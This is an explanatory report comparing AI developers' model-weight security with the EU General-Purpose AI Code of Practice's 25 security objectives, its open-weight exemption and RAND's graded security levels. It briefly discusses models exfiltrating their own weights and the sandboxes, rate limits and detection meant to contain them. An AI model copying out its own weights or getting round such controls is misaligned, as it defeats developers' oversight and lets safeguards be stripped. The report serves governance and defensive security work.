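# AI developers' model-weight security commitments compared with the EU Code of Practice

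## Why model weights are guarded and what EU law requires

Model weights, also called parameters, are the numbers an AI model learns in training. Together with a fairly short program, they determine how the model responds to any input. A large model has billions of them, stored as ordinary computer files. Training the model may occupy thousands of processors for months, while copying the files takes hours or days.

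Most developers of the most capable models keep their weights secret, and since August 2025 European Union law has required them to protect those weights. The fullest account of what the EU expects is the safety and security chapter of its General-Purpose AI Code of Practice (below, "the Code"), a voluntary rulebook published in July 2025. In that chapter, *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) lists 25 security objectives, from preventing unauthorised network access to reducing the risk that a model copies itself to outside systems. Developers also publish policies and reports about their own security. Comparing these with the Code requires distinguishing between what a company has promised, what it has disclosed and what it does.

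### What a thief gains

People normally use a closed model through a website or programming interface that runs on servers the developer controls. The developer can filter inputs and outputs, log usage, limit access to vetted customers and ban accounts. These controls are separate from the weights, so someone who steals a copy can run the model on other hardware without them. Running the largest models takes a server with several specialised processors, but cloud companies rent out such servers.

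Refusals, by contrast, are trained into the weights. A developer can fine-tune a model (train it further on a smaller set of examples) to refuse dangerous requests, and a stolen copy will at first refuse them too. But the thief can fine-tune the copy to undo this, and Samwald and colleagues list vulnerability to the removal of guardrails among the sources of risk that developers must consider. Of the safety measures they give as examples, filtering the training data probably remains most effective after a theft, because the thief has to supply any knowledge the model never learned.

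A leak is also effectively permanent. A developer that finds a danger in a model it hosts can restrict or withdraw the model, but it cannot do either to a leaked copy. One upload to a file-sharing network can produce more copies than anyone could trace. The developer may not notice the theft, because it still has its own copy.

Weights can leave a developer's control by several routes:

- Outside hackers can break into the network and copy the files.
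- An intruder in a data centre can tamper with the machines or carry off storage.
- An employee or contractor with legitimate access can pass the weights on.
- Staff can publish them by mistake, for instance by leaving them in an open storage folder.
- A model that operates inside the developer's systems could copy its own weights out, which the Code calls self-exfiltration.

### From the AI Act to the Code

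Article 55(1)(d) of the AI Act, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Obligations of providers of general-purpose AI models with systemic risk*, requires developers of these models to "ensure an adequate level of cybersecurity protection" for the models and their physical infrastructure. Systemic risk is the Act's term for large-scale harm that the most capable general-purpose models could cause. The Act presumes this risk for any model trained with more than 10^25 floating-point operations, the basic arithmetic steps of a computer. In a statement reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, the experts who chaired the Code's drafting assumed that only about 5 to 15 companies would fall under these rules and warned that the compute threshold could soon cover hundreds of models.

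Article 55 does not define "adequate" or mention weights, so an assessor has to turn to the Act's recitals, which explain the law but are not binding. *Recital 115* lists accidental leakage, unauthorised release, cyberattacks, unauthorised access and theft as risks that protection should take into account throughout the model's lifecycle. It suggests securing "model weights, algorithms, servers, and data sets". Under *Recital 114*, the duty is the same whether the developer offers the model on its own or builds it into a product.

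Article 55(2) allows developers to rely on a code of practice to demonstrate compliance until the EU has a harmonised standard, a formal European technical standard for the purpose. A developer that meets a harmonised standard is presumed to comply with the law, whereas adherence to the Code is, by the Code's own terms, not conclusive evidence of compliance. The practical benefit of signing is that the AI Office, the Commission body that supervises these models, will focus its enforcement for signatories on whether they adhere to the Code, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*.

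Commitment 6 of the Code corresponds to the cybersecurity duty. A signatory states which attackers its security is meant to stop (its "Security Goal") and adopts measures that achieve the 25 objectives. The Code does not require a fixed level of protection, such as one of the five security levels that the research organisation RAND proposed.

A developer that does not sign the Code still has the same duty under Article 55 and must show "alternative adequate means" of meeting it. It has to report its measures to the AI Office and explain why they suffice, and the European Commission suggests comparing them with the Code's in a gap analysis. It may also receive more requests for information. The law firm Latham & Watkins, in *EU AI Act* (2025), expects that the AI Office may for practical reasons look for standards comparable to the Code's, but notes that insisting on the Code itself would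 undermine its voluntary character. The 25 objectives are therefore a fair standard for assessing non-signatories too, although a signatory that misses one has departed from its own commitment, while a non-signatory has to explain the gap and may be able to justify it.

### Dates and signatories

The Commission published the Code on 10 July 2025 and, with the AI Board, a body of member-state representatives, endorsed it as adequate on 1 August. The duties took effect the next day for newly released models. The Commission's enforcement powers, including fines, followed on 2 August 2026, and developers have until 2 August 2027 to make older models comply, as the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) sets out.

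The compliance deadline depends on a model's release date. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, dates xAI's Grok 4 to 9 July 2025 and OpenAI's GPT-5 to 7 August 2025. If both reached the EU market on those days, xAI has until 2027 to bring Grok 4 into compliance, while OpenAI had no transition period for GPT-5.

The European Commission acknowledged that signatories might need time to implement the Code in full, and gave the cybersecurity measures of Commitment 6 as its example. At first, it would treat a signatory that was not yet fully compliant as acting in good faith. It made this concession because the Code was new, so the concession is a weaker excuse for incomplete compliance in late 2026 than it was in late 2025.

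In September 2026 the European Commission's page *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* listed 21 signatories, including Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI and smaller firms such as Aleph Alpha and Pleias. xAI has signed only the safety and security chapter, which covers weight security. Meta, which refused to sign, is not listed, nor are the Chinese developers Alibaba, DeepSeek, Moonshot and Z.ai.

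A company's signature does not show that Commitment 6 currently applies to it. The drafters estimated that 5 to 15 companies have models with systemic risk, so many of the 21 signatories probably have none, and Commitment 6 does not apply to those companies unless they volunteer a model for it. Signatories may also withdraw at any time, and the AI Office will review the Code at least every two years and invite them to sign any updated text. An assessor should therefore record when they checked the list and which version of the Code the company signed.

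### The open-weight exemption

Commitment 6 exempts a model if its capabilities are "inferior to the capabilities of at least one model" whose weights are publicly available for download, probably because a thief gains little from stealing a model when a better one is free. The signatory's other commitments still apply to the exempt model. Article 55 has no matching exception, so the statutory duty of adequate protection also remains, though what "adequate" means for such a model is not yet settled.

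How much the exemption takes out depends on how closely open-weight models follow the frontier. In May 2026 Epoch AI put the average lag since January at four months, or 8 points on its Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmark results into one score. These are some of the scores from that analysis:

| Model | Weights | Release | Score | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 (OpenAI) | closed | 23 April 2026 | 158.2 | 155.4–165.8 |
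| GPT-5.2 (OpenAI) | closed | 11 December 2025 | 153.7 | 150.9–161.2 |
| Kimi K2.6 (Moonshot) | open | 20 April 2026 | 151.6 | 148.4–159.3 |
| GPT-5 (OpenAI) | closed | 7 August 2025 | 150.0 | 146.4–157.6 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (Anthropic) | closed | 24 November 2025 | 149.9 | 147.3–157.3 |
| Grok 4 (xAI) | closed | 9 July 2025 | 147.4 | 144.4–154.3 |

Taken at face value, the scores would have exempted Claude Opus 4.5 when Kimi K2.6 came out, less than five months after Opus 4.5 did. GPT-5.2, released a few weeks after Opus 4.5, would have stayed covered. Another company's release would be enough to exempt a developer's model. Commitment 6 would then apply mainly to a leading developer's newest models, and a company whose best model is half a year behind the frontier might have no covered models. The 2027 deadline would also lose most of its effect on weight security, because Grok 4, OpenAI's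 o3, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 all came out before August 2025 and score below Kimi K2.6.

The scores are limited evidence, however, because Kimi K2.6's interval overlaps with that of every other model in the table, including GPT-5.5. The lag also varies by field. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* gives a lag of 6 to 7 months for cyber capabilities (October 2026) and about 7 months for a test of visual reasoning about furniture assembly. *How far behind are open models*, an analysis on the forum LessWrong, suggests that public benchmarks understate the gap by almost a factor of two. It also notes that testers often run open models through outside hosting companies, which may degrade the models and make the gap look larger than it is.

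Suppose a five-month-old closed model has fallen behind an open model on the general index but still leads in finding and exploiting software flaws. The Code does not settle whether the closed model's capabilities are "inferior", because Commitment 6 contains no benchmark, margin of error or rule for mixed results. Comparing overall averages would exempt the closed model, but that fits poorly with the exemption's purpose, because a thief would gain a cyber capability that is not yet freely available. Requiring the open model to win on every task would make the exemption too narrow, since almost any model leads at something.

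The more defensible reading considers only capabilities that bear on the systemic risks specified in the Code: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, loss of control, cyber offence and harmful manipulation. The Code gives this reading some support, since Samwald and colleagues ask that its provisions be interpreted in light of the aim of assessing and mitigating systemic risk. Appendix 2.2 also sets out a stricter, risk-by-risk comparison for a different purpose, deciding when a model is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model and so qualifies for lighter treatment. The model may not score above the reference on any relevant benchmark, apart from negligible or immaterial differences, and the developer must add a safety margin for uncertainty. Developers are not obliged to apply this test to Commitment 6, but an assessor could reasonably ask why they had not.

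The glossary narrows the exemption further in two ways. For comparisons, "model" means a single version, so a developer cannot combine one open model that is better at coding with another that is better at biology. "Model" also means a general-purpose model with systemic risk, and read literally, this requires the open model to have systemic risk too. Epoch AI estimates the training compute of Kimi K2.5, the predecessor of Kimi K2.6, at 5.8 × 10^24 operations and that of DeepSeek-V3.2 at 4.2 × 10^24, both below the threshold at which the Act presumes systemic risk. A model below the threshold can still qualify on its capabilities, so whether these models qualify is arguable. A developer that claims the exemption should at least name the open model and version it relies on, the date of the comparison and the results on risk-relevant tests.

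### When the duty begins and ends

The Act's definition of a general-purpose model leaves out models used for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market. But the Code's signatories accept that the lifecycle includes development before release, so for them the Code also covers the weights of a model still in training.

The duty under Commitment 6 lasts until the developer makes the weights publicly available for download or securely deletes them. The archived weights of a retired model therefore still need protection, unless the open-weight exemption applies. Publishing one version of a model should not end the duty for the others. If a developer publishes a safety-trained version but keeps back one without refusal training, the unpublished version is still worth stealing.

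## The Code's 25 security objectives and how they work

Commitment 6 requires security good enough to keep the systemic risks from unauthorised release, unauthorised access and theft acceptable. An assessor can review the commitment in the order a signatory carries it out, starting with the Security Goal, then the 25 objectives of Appendix 4, and finally the Model Report, in which the signatory describes the model's risks and safeguards to the AI Office.

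### The Security Goal

Measure 6.1 requires the Security Goal to name attackers "including non-state external threats, insider threats, and other expected threat actors". The Code's glossary defines "including" as introducing a minimum, so a signatory may add attackers but may not omit any of these groups.

The glossary defines non-state external threats by their resources. Samwald and colleagues describe attackers roughly comparable to ten experienced cybersecurity professionals who spend several months and up to EUR 1 million on a single operation. They start with major attack infrastructure but no access to the target. An assessor can compare this description with a company's statement. For example, a company that claims to keep out only opportunistic hackers has set a lower goal than the Code permits.

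The Code's definition of insider threats includes senior managers, researchers, industrial spies who get themselves hired, and AI models with access to sensitive resources, as well as accidental leaks. But it contains no measure of strength comparable to the ten professionals and EUR 1 million, so it does not specify whether a signatory must withstand one dishonest engineer or several working together.

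The Code does not define "other expected threat actors." State intelligence services are the obvious candidates, since they can spend far more than EUR 1 million and wait far longer than several months, but the Code does not name them. Whether a signatory should expect them depends partly on its models, because it must consider at least the models' current and expected capabilities when setting its Security Goal. A developer whose own tests show that a model could substantially help with cyberattacks would struggle to argue that no state would want to steal it. Because expected capabilities also count, a goal that suits today's models may be too low for a model still in training.

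### The objectives and their listed measures

Each item in Appendix 4 states an objective and lists a measure, marked (a), for achieving it. Appendix 4.1 covers general company security, 4.2 the protection of weights in storage and use, 4.3 the software interfaces through which people and programs access the weights, 4.4 insiders, and 4.5 checks on whether the other protections work. The table describes all 25 objectives in plain words, using the Code's numbering.

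| No. | Objective | Listed measure |
|---|---|---|
| 4.1(1) | Prevent unauthorised network access | Strong identity and access management: limits on sharing devices and accounts, multi-factor login, strong passwords, access management tools, 802.1X (a device must identify itself before the network carries its traffic), zero trust (the system checks every request, even from inside the network), equal protection for wireless and wired networks, separate guest networks |
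| 4.1(2) | Reduce the risk of social engineering (tricking staff into giving access) | Email filters for suspicious attachments, links and other phishing attempts |
| 4.1(3) | Reduce the risk of malware infection and malicious use of portable devices | Policies on removable media, such as USB sticks |
| 4.1(4) | Reduce the risk that attackers exploit software flaws or run malicious code | Regular software updates and patches |
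| 4.2(1) | Account for every stored copy of the weights, on all devices and in all locations | A secure internal registry of those devices and locations |
| 4.2(2) | Prevent unauthorised copying of weights to unmanaged devices (those the company does not administer) | Access management on all devices that store weights, with alerts when someone copies to an unmanaged device |
| 4.2(3) | Prevent unauthorised access to weights in transit and in storage | Encryption, as appropriate, with at least 256-bit security and with keys on a Trusted Platform Module (a chip that shields keys from ordinary software) |
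| 4.2(4) | Prevent unauthorised access to weights in temporary storage | Decryption only for legitimate use, and only into memory that loses its contents when the power goes off |
| 4.2(5) | Prevent unauthorised access to weights in use | Confidential computing, as appropriate (the processor handles the weights in a protected area that other software on the machine cannot read) |
| 4.2(6) | Prevent unauthorised physical access to systems that host weights | Entry to data centres and other sensitive sites for required staff only, with regular inspections for unauthorised people and devices |
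| 4.3(1) | Prevent unnecessary access to weights through interfaces | Explicit authorisation of required software and people only, enforced by multi-factor authentication and checked at least every six months |
| 4.3(2) | Reduce the risk of exploitable flaws and data leaks in interfaces | Thorough review by a security team, automated review to the highest standard used for other sensitive code, or both |
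| 4.3(3) | Reduce the risk that weights leave through an interface | Hardened interfaces, for instance with output rate limiting (a cap on how much data can leave in a given time) |
| 4.3(4) | Reduce the risk from insiders and compromised accounts | A limit on how many people have access through interfaces without such hardening |
| 4.4(1) | Protect weights from insiders who seek work with the company in order to reach them | Background checks on employees and contractors who have, or might reasonably obtain, access to unreleased weights or to the systems that control that access |
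| 4.4(2) | Make staff aware of insider threats | Training on recognising and reporting them |
| 4.4(3) | Reduce the risk of self-exfiltration by a model | Sandboxes (isolated environments) around models, such as virtual machines |
| 4.4(4) | Reduce the risk of sabotage to a model's training and use | Checks of training data for signs of tampering |
| 4.5(1) | Obtain independent external validation of security if internal expertise is inadequate | Regular independent external security reviews, as appropriate |
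| 4.5(2) | Validate network and physical access controls and find gaps | Frequent red-teaming (staged attacks on the company's own defences), as appropriate |
| 4.5(3) | Validate the integrity of network software | Competitive bug bounties (payments to outsiders who report flaws) for public-facing systems, as appropriate |
| 4.5(4) | Validate the protections against insiders | Periodic integrity testing of personnel |
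| 4.5(5) | Make it easier to report security problems | Secure channels for third parties |
| 4.5(6) | Detect suspicious or malicious activity | Endpoint detection and response (software that watches individual computers for signs of attack), intrusion detection systems, or both, on all networks and devices |
| 4.5(7) | Respond to malicious activity promptly and effectively | A security team that monitors alerts, handles incidents and manages recovery |

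Assessors who want to link to single provisions may find the unofficial web edition, *Code of Practice* (Zacherl, 2025), more convenient than the PDF. Zacherl reproduces Appendix 4 but tells readers to treat the official PDF as authoritative. This matters because the two versions differ in Appendix 2.2, the test for "similarly safe or safer" models.

In Appendices 4.2 and 4.3, "unreleased" more plausibly means "unpublished" than "not yet available to customers", because the duty lasts until the weights are deleted or published. The weights of a model offered through a website or programming interface would therefore remain covered.

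Seven objectives call for prevention, and eight, including the one on self-exfiltration, call for reducing risk. Taken literally, these terms don't set a usable standard, because no one can guarantee prevention and almost any precaution reduces risk. The Security Goal provides that standard, since a signatory's measures must be good enough to meet it. Preventing unauthorised network access therefore means keeping out the attackers the signatory has named, and reducing a risk means reducing it enough to stop them.

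A signatory can adopt some of the listed measures and still miss their objectives. An email filter does not stop a caller who imitates a manager's voice. A policy on USB sticks works only if people follow it, and an alert that someone has copied the weights may arrive after the copy has left the developer's systems.

The text suggests that implementing the Appendix 4 measures alone would not be enough to fulfil Commitment 6. Measure 8.1, on who in a company is responsible for managing risk, "is presumed to be fulfilled" if a signatory takes the steps it lists. Commitment 6 has no such presumption, and Measure 6.2 treats the Appendix 4 measures as the minimum within a wider duty to meet the Security Goal. Comparing neighbouring provisions is a standard method of legal interpretation. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) applies it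 to Commitment 8, along with the ordinary meaning of the words, their purpose and the principle of proportionality. But the report does not interpret Commitment 6, and a signatory could argue that the drafters considered the listed measures sufficient.

### How the technical measures work together

A thief can steal a model's weights while they are stored on a disk, sent over a network, loaded in a server's memory or used in a processor's calculations.

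Model weights are encrypted on disk and when sent over the network. Guessing a key is infeasible with 256-bit security, so an attacker would try to steal the stored key instead. A Trusted Platform Module makes this harder by keeping the key in a separate chip, so someone who steals only the disk can't read the data. The chip can also withhold the key if someone has changed the machine's startup software.

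A model normally has to be decrypted before it can run, and disk encryption does not protect the decrypted copy. Keeping the decrypted weights only in temporary memory ensures that no readable file remains after a crash or restart, but an administrator, or a hacker with an administrator's rights, can still read the memory while the model runs. Confidential computing addresses this by having the processor set up a trusted execution environment, a protected area whose contents the operating system and the cloud company's staff cannot read. The hardware can also provide attestation, a signed statement identifying the software running there, which a key server can check before it releases the decryption key.

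Even with confidential computing, a flaw in the approved program can expose the weights, because that program can read them. A large model also runs on many processors at once, and every processor and every link between them needs the same protection. The Code probably includes confidential computing only "as appropriate" because of its cost and the limited choice of suitable hardware.

Output rate limiting relies on model weights being large files. An intruder can copy one terabyte of weights in about 17 minutes over a connection that carries one gigabyte per second. With a cap of one megabyte per second, the same copy takes more than 11 days, and at ten kilobytes per second it takes over three years. The cap has to apply to all data leaving the system combined, because otherwise an intruder could split the copy across many accounts. The cap works the same way whether the thief is an outsider,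 an employee or a model.

Delaying a theft helps only if someone notices it before it is complete. Endpoint detection software might flag a program that reads unusually large files and then contacts an unknown address, while an intrusion detection system typically looks for suspicious network traffic. Both produce alerts, many of them false, and the security team in objective 4.5(7) has to sort them and act. A rate limit that delays a theft by 11 days achieves little if nobody reads the alerts for two weeks. An assessor should therefore check how the measures work together, as well as whether each one exists.

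### Replacing a listed measure

Measure 6.2 lets a signatory replace any listed measure, for example to suit its organisational structure or infrastructure, as long as the alternative achieves the same objective. The Code does not require permission in advance.

Objective 4.2(1), for example, requires accountability over all stored copies of the weights and lists a secure registry as the means. If a developer ran its models on thousands of rented servers, many of which it started and shut down within hours, its registry would constantly be out of date. The developer could instead store the weights only in encrypted form and set up a central key service that checks each server's identity and software before releasing a key, and logs every key it releases.

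An assessor can check the substitute against each part of the objective, which calls for accountability for all stored copies across all devices and locations. The key service's log records which servers could decrypt the weights and when. But it misses encrypted copies that nobody has opened, such as a backup or a file that an employee has moved to another storage account, and these become readable if the key leaks. It also misses any decrypted copy that a program writes to disk once the server has its key. The key service alone therefore does not achieve the objective.

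The developer could close these gaps by blocking servers from writing decrypted weights to disk and by automatically scanning all its storage for files that match the weights, encrypted or not. Together, these controls might track copies more reliably than a registry that staff update by hand. The developer could test this by hiding dummy weight files in randomly chosen places and recording how many the scan finds and how quickly. The results would be much better evidence than a general assurance that the new system is equivalent.

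The assessor should also check what else depends on the substitute. The same key service probably supports the encryption required by objective 4.2(3), so an intruder who took it over could decrypt the weights and erase the record of doing so. Keeping the log on a separate system that the key service's administrators cannot alter would reduce this risk.

Developers may use substitute security measures under the Code. If a developer can demonstrate equal or better security by a more efficient method, the Code's recitals treat this as an advance in the state of the art that merits wider adoption. A written rule against unrecorded copies would fail as a substitute, however, because it cannot show where the copies are.

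### What the AI Office receives

Under Measure 7.3, point 3, the Model Report has to describe:

- the Security Goal;
- all the security measures the signatory has implemented;
- how these measures meet the goal, including how far they align with international standards or other guidance, such as RAND's report on securing model weights;
- for every listed measure the signatory has replaced, why the alternative achieves the objective.

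A signatory must report how its security aligns with RAND's guidance but need not reach any particular level. It must also supply any available reports from independent external security reviews, as far as confidentiality permits. Small and medium-sized companies may give less detail.

The AI Office gets the Model Report without redactions, except those that national security laws require, while the public gets at most a summary. The report is normally due by the time the model goes on the market. If the AI Office believes the signatory is acting in good faith, the full report may follow up to 15 business days later. In the meantime, the signatory must provide an interim report on why it considers the risks acceptable and how the model changes the risk landscape. This interim report need not include the security description, so a model could be on the market for three weeks before the AI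 Office learns its Security Goal.

A signatory must update its reports on its most capable models at least every six months, with some exceptions. It must also update a model's report when it has reason to think that its case for acceptable risk no longer holds. If a serious cybersecurity breach involves a model, including the theft of its weights, the signatory must submit a separate initial report within five days of learning of the model's involvement.

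The signatory's Safety and Security Framework, its general policy on managing systemic risk, must outline the safety and security measures it plans to take at each tier of risk. METR (2025), a research organisation that evaluates AI models, publishes a template for such frameworks, based mainly on the Code, with a section for security. A signatory must also keep track of the key decisions behind its risk management and give this information to the AI Office on request.

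The AI Office sent developers its first formal requests for information in late August 2026, shortly after its enforcement powers took effect. According to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* (2026), one set of requests concerned safety and security, focusing on protecting models against physical, human and AI-related risks. The Commission has not named the recipients. Each request must warn of possible fines for incorrect, incomplete or misleading information, and the AI Office may evaluate a model itself if the answers are insufficient. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* describes the requests as less simple than their title, "Simple request for information", suggests.

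### What loosens the duty

The phrase "as appropriate" qualifies five of the 25 listed measures (encryption, confidential computing, external security reviews, red-teaming and bug bounties) but does not appear in any of the objectives. A signatory that considers confidential computing inappropriate for its systems still has to prevent unauthorised access to weights in use, and should be able to name its alternative control.

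The glossary also limits the phrase by defining "appropriate" as suitable and necessary for assessing or mitigating systemic risk, whether through best practice, the state of the art or something more advanced. Inconvenience is therefore a weak reason to omit a measure. But best practice means whatever developers of these models accept as working best, so an industry with weak security could in principle lower the standard. The recitals partly guard against this by setting an expectation that appropriate measures will require at least the state of the art in many cases.

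The provisions on assurance are the loosest. Objective 4.5(1) calls for independent external validation only "if internal expertise is inadequate", and the signatory makes that judgement first. The Code also qualifies the objective's listed measure with "as appropriate". A company with a large security team could conclude that it needs no outside review, in which case the same people would design the defences, assess them and decide against outside scrutiny. Words such as "regular", "frequent" and "periodic" add little, because the Code does not define them. The only numerical minimums in Appendix 4 are 256-bit encryption and a six-monthly check of who has access.

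Measure 6.2 also allows a signatory to phase in its security "in line with the increase in model capabilities". This makes sense for a model early in training, which may not yet be worth stealing. But capabilities can grow faster than a company can rebuild its infrastructure. Confidential computing may require different processors, and a developer that waits for a worrying test result before ordering them will hold dangerous weights under the old protections for months.

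Other provisions make it harder to delay security. The Security Goal must reflect expected capabilities, and the Framework must estimate when the signatory will reach the next risk tier. Measure 4.2 requires a signatory to act before going ahead if it can reasonably foresee that risks will soon be unacceptable. An assessor with access to the Framework could compare the estimated date of the next tier with the date when security for that tier will be ready. If the security comes later, the signatory is staging it too slowly.

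### A goal the company sets itself

Developers' most important freedom under the Code is in setting the Security Goal, because it determines how strict each of the 25 objectives is. Suppose company A aims to stop the Code's ten professionals and a single dishonest employee, and argues that it does not expect states to attack. Company B aims to stop the intelligence services of major powers. Both have to prevent unauthorised network access, but good commercial security might be enough for A, while B might have to isolate whole networks and build special facilities. A could truthfully report that it meets all 25 objectives, and B that it falls short on several, even though B's weights are much harder to steal.

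The whole commitment is supposed to rest on whether risk is acceptable, but CSET (2025), a policy research centre at Georgetown University, points out that developers also decide for themselves what level of risk they will accept. They have to set the criteria in advance, which in CSET's view prevents them from adjusting their tolerance just before a release. However, the criteria could still be lenient from the start.

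There is a good case for flexibility over which security measures developers use. A developer with its own data centres can decide who enters them, while one that rents servers must rely on its contract and the cloud company's guards. Some cloud operators use security chips of their own design instead of a standard Trusted Platform Module. Techniques also change, so a detailed list from July 2025 could soon oblige companies to maintain outdated controls. In a statement reproduced by the Future of Life Institute, the chairs recommended that, beyond periodic reviews, the AI Office issue guidance continuously and be able to make emergency updates in very rare cases.

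These arguments are weaker when applied to the Security Goal. Differences in infrastructure explain why two companies need different controls, but not why one company's model weights should be easier to steal. A better argument is that some models are more dangerous than others, so a uniform goal would either burden developers of weaker models or leave the strongest models under-protected. But the Code could have allowed for this by setting, for each level of capability, a minimum set of attackers that developers must defend against. Its drafts did contain a fixed security level, and a METR template that probably dates from the drafting period requires at least the third of RAND's five security levels.

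The final text still sets a meaningful minimum, since many ordinary companies could not withstand an attack by ten professionals with several months and EUR 1 million. That minimum is too low for a model that a state might want, so any requirement for stronger protection depends on the phrase "other expected threat actors".

The AI Office could make that phrase more specific, since the Code is to be interpreted in line with the Office's guidance. It has already interpreted another open-ended provision strictly. Digital Magazin's *Brüssels KI-Büro zieht rote Linien für riskante Modelle* (2026) reports that, at a July 2026 meeting with signatories about post-market monitoring and copyright, the AI Office said companies could rely on marginal-risk clauses only in exceptional circumstances and with strict evidence. These clauses generally let a developer discount risks that other available models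 already pose. Similar guidance on the Security Goal might require a signatory to explain why it does not expect a state to attack.

### How far beyond existing practice

CSET judged in July 2025 that the chapter sets a minimum standard of risk management "that goes far beyond current industry practices". As evidence, it cites one assessment that found risk thresholds almost universally undefined, and another in which fewer than half of the companies reviewed reported substantive testing for dangerous capabilities. Neither finding concerns how companies protect their weights, but if CSET's judgment also holds for security, companies' public statements should fall well short of the 25 objectives.

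A more direct test is to compare the provisions with companies' documents. *Mapping Industry Practices to the EU AI Act's GPAI Code of Practice* (Stelling, Yang and colleagues, 2025) did this for the Code's third draft. Comparisons with the final text have to allow for later changes, especially to the Security Goal. They should also treat the objectives separately, because some are much harder to meet than others. Multi-factor login, software updates and email filters have long been routine in large companies. CSET's judgement is more plausible for confidential computing, sandboxes against self-exfiltration and integrity testing of staff.

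## Graded security levels and the Code's retreat from a fixed one

*Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024), which the Code names as an example of security guidance, offers a common scale for comparing companies' Security Goals. It sorts attackers into five grades of operational capacity (OC1 to OC5) and defences into five matching security levels (SL1 to SL5). The Code's third draft set SL3 as a minimum. The final text sets no level, although its description of attackers still matches RAND's description of OC3 almost word for word.

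### How RAND built its scales

RAND's researchers interviewed 32 experts. Fourteen worked at frontier AI companies, eight of them in senior security posts, and four were independent experts who had previously worked at such companies. The rest came from government, the security industry and insider-threat research. From the interviews and published cases, the researchers compiled 38 ways an attacker could obtain a model's weights, ranging from exploiting unpatched software to a military takeover. They found real-world uses of most of these methods. They also included some that experts thought likely to emerge, or that several experts said states had used in secret.

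The experts then estimated how likely a single operation of each grade would be to succeed by each route. They assumed the target was an average technology company with only SL1 protection. A score of 1 means a chance of up to 20 per cent, 2 means 20 to 40 per cent, 3 means 40 to 60, 4 means 60 to 80, and 5 means more than 80. "Success" means any step that brings the attacker closer to the weights, so the scores do not measure the chance of a complete theft.

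RAND's *Securing AI Model Weights* scores bribing someone for help at 1 for an OC2 attacker and 4 for OC3. It scores an armed break-in at 1 for OC3, 2 for OC4 and 4 for OC5, and getting a spy hired at 1 for OC3, 3 for OC4 and 5 for OC5. The Code's definition of insider threats includes such spies, so it covers an attack that RAND's experts expected mainly from states.

RAND used these scores to help decide which defences belong to which level. It placed each defence at the lowest level whose matching attacker scored above 1 on the route it blocks, then adjusted the lists over several rounds with the experts. Nine of the 38 routes (eight by RAND's own count) score 1 for every attacker up to OC3 and higher for states. A company that plans only for OC3 could largely ignore these routes, which include eavesdropping on a machine's electromagnetic emissions and breaking into tamper-resistant hardware.

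| Grade | Attacker | Typical resources | Matching security level |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | OC1: amateurs | One person with limited expertise, several days, up to $1,000 | SL1 can likely stop amateur attempts |
| 2 | OC2: professional opportunists | One broadly capable person, several weeks, up to $10,000, personal attack infrastructure | SL2 can likely stop most professional opportunistic attempts |
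| 3 | OC3: cybercrime syndicates and insiders | Ten experienced professionals, several months, up to $1 million, major attack infrastructure but no access; or an insider with far fewer resources but significant access | SL3 can likely stop both |
| 4 | OC4: standard operations by leading state agencies and similar institutions | 100 people with varied skills, a year, up to $10 million, state resources such as legal cover and intercepted communications | SL4 can likely stop most such operations |
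| 5 | OC5: top-priority operations by the most capable institutions | 1,000 people with expertise years ahead of public knowledge, years of work, up to $1 billion, access built up over decades | SL5 could plausibly be claimed to stop most such operations |

RAND estimates that the most capable states can each carry out more than 100 OC4 attacks a year, whereas OC5 covers only their few highest-priority attacks.

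### What each level adds

For each level, RAND gives a benchmark list of the measures it considers roughly the minimum for stopping the matching attackers. The lists are cumulative, so a company at SL3 has also implemented everything in SL1 and SL2.

At SL2, a company applies ordinary security measures thoroughly. It keeps the weights on servers and off laptops, encrypts them with 256-bit keys, requires hardware security keys for sensitive access and has an outside firm test its defences. RAND leaves insiders out of the threat model for this level, even though it calls them one of the biggest risks to such a system.

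SL3 adds protection against insiders. The main change is that even authorised staff can no longer read the weight files directly. RAND suggests three ways for them to work instead. They can use reviewed software that returns only limited results, such as the model's answers; run any code they like in a secure environment that caps how much data leaves it; or work freely on an isolated network, in a room that storage devices may not enter or leave.

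RAND also proposes letting at most 100 people access the capped environment, 50 access the isolated network and 20 copy the weights. At least two people would have to approve any change to sensitive code, and several people, including a senior executive, would have to approve copying the full weights. The company would also need two independent layers of defence, each of which should protect the weights even if the other fails completely.

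SL4 is meant to stop state agencies, which may know of many unreported software flaws. Critical protections therefore move into hardware. Low-bandwidth cables, for instance, can limit the total data leaving the weight storage each year to about 5 per cent of the weights' size. Confidential computing protects the weights while the model runs. The number of independent security layers rises from two to four, and the security team grows from at least two dozen people (or 5 per cent of all staff, if that is more) to about 100. RAND expects SL4 to reduce productivity and convenience much more than SL3.

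SL5 requires eight independent layers of security, armed guards and, except for models in production, a network with no outside connection. In 2024 RAND judged that nobody could yet achieve it.

### How the fixed level left the Code

The drafters initially wanted more measurable duties than the final Code contains. In *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, Oliver, Peukert, Samwald and colleagues (2024) planned to attach key performance indicators to the measures so that developers would clearly understand how to meet them. They also wanted stricter requirements for higher tiers of risk, and suggested, for example, that finding a certain capability in a model should trigger a specific set of safeguards.

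The *Third Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) dropped the indicators, strengthened the reporting duties and said not to expect indicators in the final version. The Commission published the draft on 11 March 2025 and took written feedback until 30 March (European Commission, *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice published*, 2025).

The evidence that the Code's third draft set an SL3 minimum comes from METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)*, a sample policy for a hypothetical developer based mainly on that draft. The sample commits the developer to "at least RAND SL3 security goals" and to higher ones for riskier models. The developer would need SL4 or above before developing a model that could substantially automate AI research, although METR adds that such measures do not yet exist. METR says the Code does not prescribe the sample's wording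 for individual risk tiers, so the SL4 requirement may be METR's own illustration. Because the sample paraphrases the draft, it is good evidence that the draft had an SL3 minimum but weaker evidence of how strict its wording was.

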